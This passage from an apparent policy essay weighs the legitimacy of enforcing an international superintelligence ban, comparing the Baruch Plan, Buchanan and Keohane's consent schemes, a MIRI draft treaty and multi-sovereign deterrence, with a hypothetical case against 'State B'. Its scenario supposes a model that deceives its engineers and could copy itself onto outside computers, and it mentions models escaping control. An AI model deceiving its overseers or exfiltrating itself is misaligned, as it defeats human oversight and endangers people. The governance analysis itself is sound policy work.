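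The last step of the scheme, in which a coalition of democracies takes over from the Security Council, addresses a real problem. Koplow's *Enforcing Nuclear Disarmament* (2016) argues that the veto lets a single state block enforcement that most others want, and that the world needs a lawful alternative for the gravest threats.

The argument for keeping the veto is that it prevents wars between great powers. Inis Claude, a scholar of the UN whom Buchanan and Keohane quote, likened it to "a fuse in an electrical circuit", which cuts off the lights to stop the house from burning down. If China vetoed a strike on a Chinese data centre and a coalition of democracies launched it anyway, the coalition would be overriding the veto when it was most needed to prevent such a war. The danger would be much lower if the target were a small State B with no powerful allies.

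Peter Sutch, whom Banta also cites, objected that such a coalition gives some states special rights to govern others. Buchanan and Keohane themselves later turned against the idea. They still thought that democracies tended to make better decisions about intervention, but they argued that elected leaders answer to their own voters and may discount the harm they do to foreigners. They also expected China and Russia to treat the coalition as a hostile alliance, which would make cooperation on other matters harder. This would be an especially serious problem for AI, because a ban needs China's cooperation more than almost any other country's.

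By 2011 the two preferred an arrangement based on advance consent. A fragile democracy would authorise partners of its choice to intervene if, for example, the army overthrew its elected government. A legitimate government could revoke the permission at any time, and the Security Council could cancel it by a vote in which no member had a veto.

A similar contract could work for AI. A country could invite named partners to shut down one of its laboratories if a model escaped control and the country's own officials could not stop it. This consent would be convincing because the country could withdraw it, whereas a state that leaves the draft superintelligence treaty remains subject to Protective Actions. But State B would not sign such a contract if it thought its project was safe and its neighbours were looking for an excuse to stop the project.

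### What the draft treaty adds

Nearly all of the draft treaty's safeguards apply after the decision to attack. *If Anyone Builds It* would require the attacker to make a public statement, but the statement would not have to include any evidence. Under Buchanan and Keohane's scheme, the attacker would have to argue its case beforehand, when the attack could still be prevented if the case was weak.

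The rule for ending an attack is stronger, because the attacker must stop once the treaty's agency issues its certification, even if it would rather continue. This gives an outside body some power over how long an attack lasts, but none over whether it begins.

The Executive Council's later review can lead to real penalties, but Article XII does not require the attacker to deposit anything or compensate the target. An impartial commission would also have to be independent of the United States and China, the only reviewers at first in the MIRI version.

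The draft does better at giving states reasons to join. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes shared computers, technical help and cost-sharing, partly out of concern that small countries would stay out because monitoring costs them more relative to the size of their economies. The founding members, which the team expects to include the United States and China, would do much of the expensive early work. The coalition would also pay for former AI developers to move into safer research.

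For State B, these benefits could matter more than any argument about legitimacy. It wants new medicines and a better power grid, and could pursue both on supervised computers without building anything near superintelligence. If it joined for that reason, State A would not need to enforce anything.

The offer is less generous than it looks, though, because State B would have to trust the same states that had cut off its chips to keep the computers available. If the coalition could switch off State B's access during an unrelated trade dispute, State B would have given up its independence for a service it might lose. A guarantee that only a vote of all the members could end its access would make the offer much fairer.

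### Owning the technology together

Some proposals for AI are closer to Baruch's, because they would let an international body build what individual states may not. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a consortium that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a ban on everyone else and share the benefits among themselves. No single member could then keep the technology for itself. But if State B stayed outside, it would face a group of countries with a technology it was not allowed to have. The three did not try to work out the rules for enforcing the ban.

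A more recent idea, multi-sovereign deterrence, is meant to keep such a body from becoming too powerful. An international organisation would gather most of the computing power for the most advanced AI into a few secure facilities. It could cut off access to the machines, and every participating country would have its own ways to monitor and stop the work. These range from shared off-switches to, in extreme cases, intervention by one state alone. The idea extends Mutual Assured AI Malfunction to countries that could not sabotage a superpower by themselves.

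This would give a small member real protection against the large ones. But the more countries that can halt a project, the more likely a mistaken halt becomes, as Bostrom and colleagues' argument implies. Whether that matters depends on how the project is halted. A mistaken use of an off-switch might lose a few days' work before the organisation could restart the machines, whereas a mistaken air strike could start a war. The right to use the off-switch could therefore be widely shared, but using force should require many governments to agree.

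The problem of consent also applies to this idea. Its supporters would announce in advance what would trigger intervention, partly to persuade reluctant countries to join. A country that joined because it feared attack would have consented only in the doubtful sense discussed earlier.

### Six tests

The table compares four of these proposals.

| Test | Baruch Plan | Buchanan and Keohane | MIRI draft | Multi-sovereign deterrence |
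|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open membership | Yes | Partly; only democracies could join the fallback coalition | Yes, but at first only two states sit on the Council | Yes |
| Same limits for the enforcer | Only after the controls worked | Same procedure for every attacker, but no duty to disarm | Yes, among members | Yes, among members |
| Approval before force | Yes, without a veto | Yes, from the Security Council or the coalition | No | Not in extreme cases |
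| Independent evidence | Yes, from the Authority's inspectors | The attacker's evidence, tested in debate | From inspectors in member states; elsewhere the attacker may rely on its own | Both the organisation and each state monitor |
| Later review with consequences | No | Yes | Yes, but the United States or China could block it | Unclear |
| Compensation | No | Yes, if the attack was unjustified | No | Unclear |

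None of the four arrangements clearly passes every test, but they have different strengths, so a designer could combine them. In State B's case, the combination might work as follows.

State A and its partners give up superintelligence first and open their own data centres to international inspectors. They set up a council on which smaller countries hold most of the seats and no member has a veto. They offer State B a seat and a guaranteed share of supervised computing power for its medicines and power grid. State B declines the offer and starts its training run.

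State A then gives its evidence to a panel of scientists from countries that neither build advanced AI nor sell chips. State B may answer the evidence and invite the panel to inspect the laboratory. The panel finds that the model has deceived its own engineers and could probably copy itself onto outside computers. Sanctions and talks have failed, so two-thirds of the council votes to allow a cyber operation that stops the run without wrecking the machines. State A puts down a large deposit before the operation begins. Afterwards, State B receives payment for its lost computing time whatever the reviewers decide, and much more if they find that State A misled the panel.

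All this might take several weeks, which is acceptable if the run lasts for months. If the model might escape within days, State A would have to act first and explain later, and the deposit and the review would matter even more.

State B could no longer complain that State A had judged its own case, exempted itself or taken something without paying for it. Its complaint about having no vote would be much weaker, since its government had turned down a seat that would have given it the say the all-subjected principle requires. If State B were a dictatorship, though, its people might never have heard about the offer.

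If State B were a nuclear power, the council's vote would make the operation fairer but not much safer, because State B might retaliate even if every neutral country thought the decision was right.

Even a weak State B could still make one objection, that it never gave the council any authority over it. Someone who declines to join a club is not bound by its rules, however fair they are. The council's vote also could not make an attack lawful, since only the Security Council can authorise force against a state that has neither consented nor attacked anyone. Redesigning the council cannot remove the objection, because only State B's agreement would do that.

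How much the objection matters depends on what the panel found. If it found that the model was about to escape, State B's refusal matters little, because the people in danger had not agreed to the risk either. But suppose the panel was divided, with most members putting the chance of catastrophe at 2% and State B's scientists putting it at 0.01%. The council could still vote to act on the higher figure. It would then be deciding how much risk State B may take, using an estimate that State B had honest reasons to reject and an authority that State B had never accepted.
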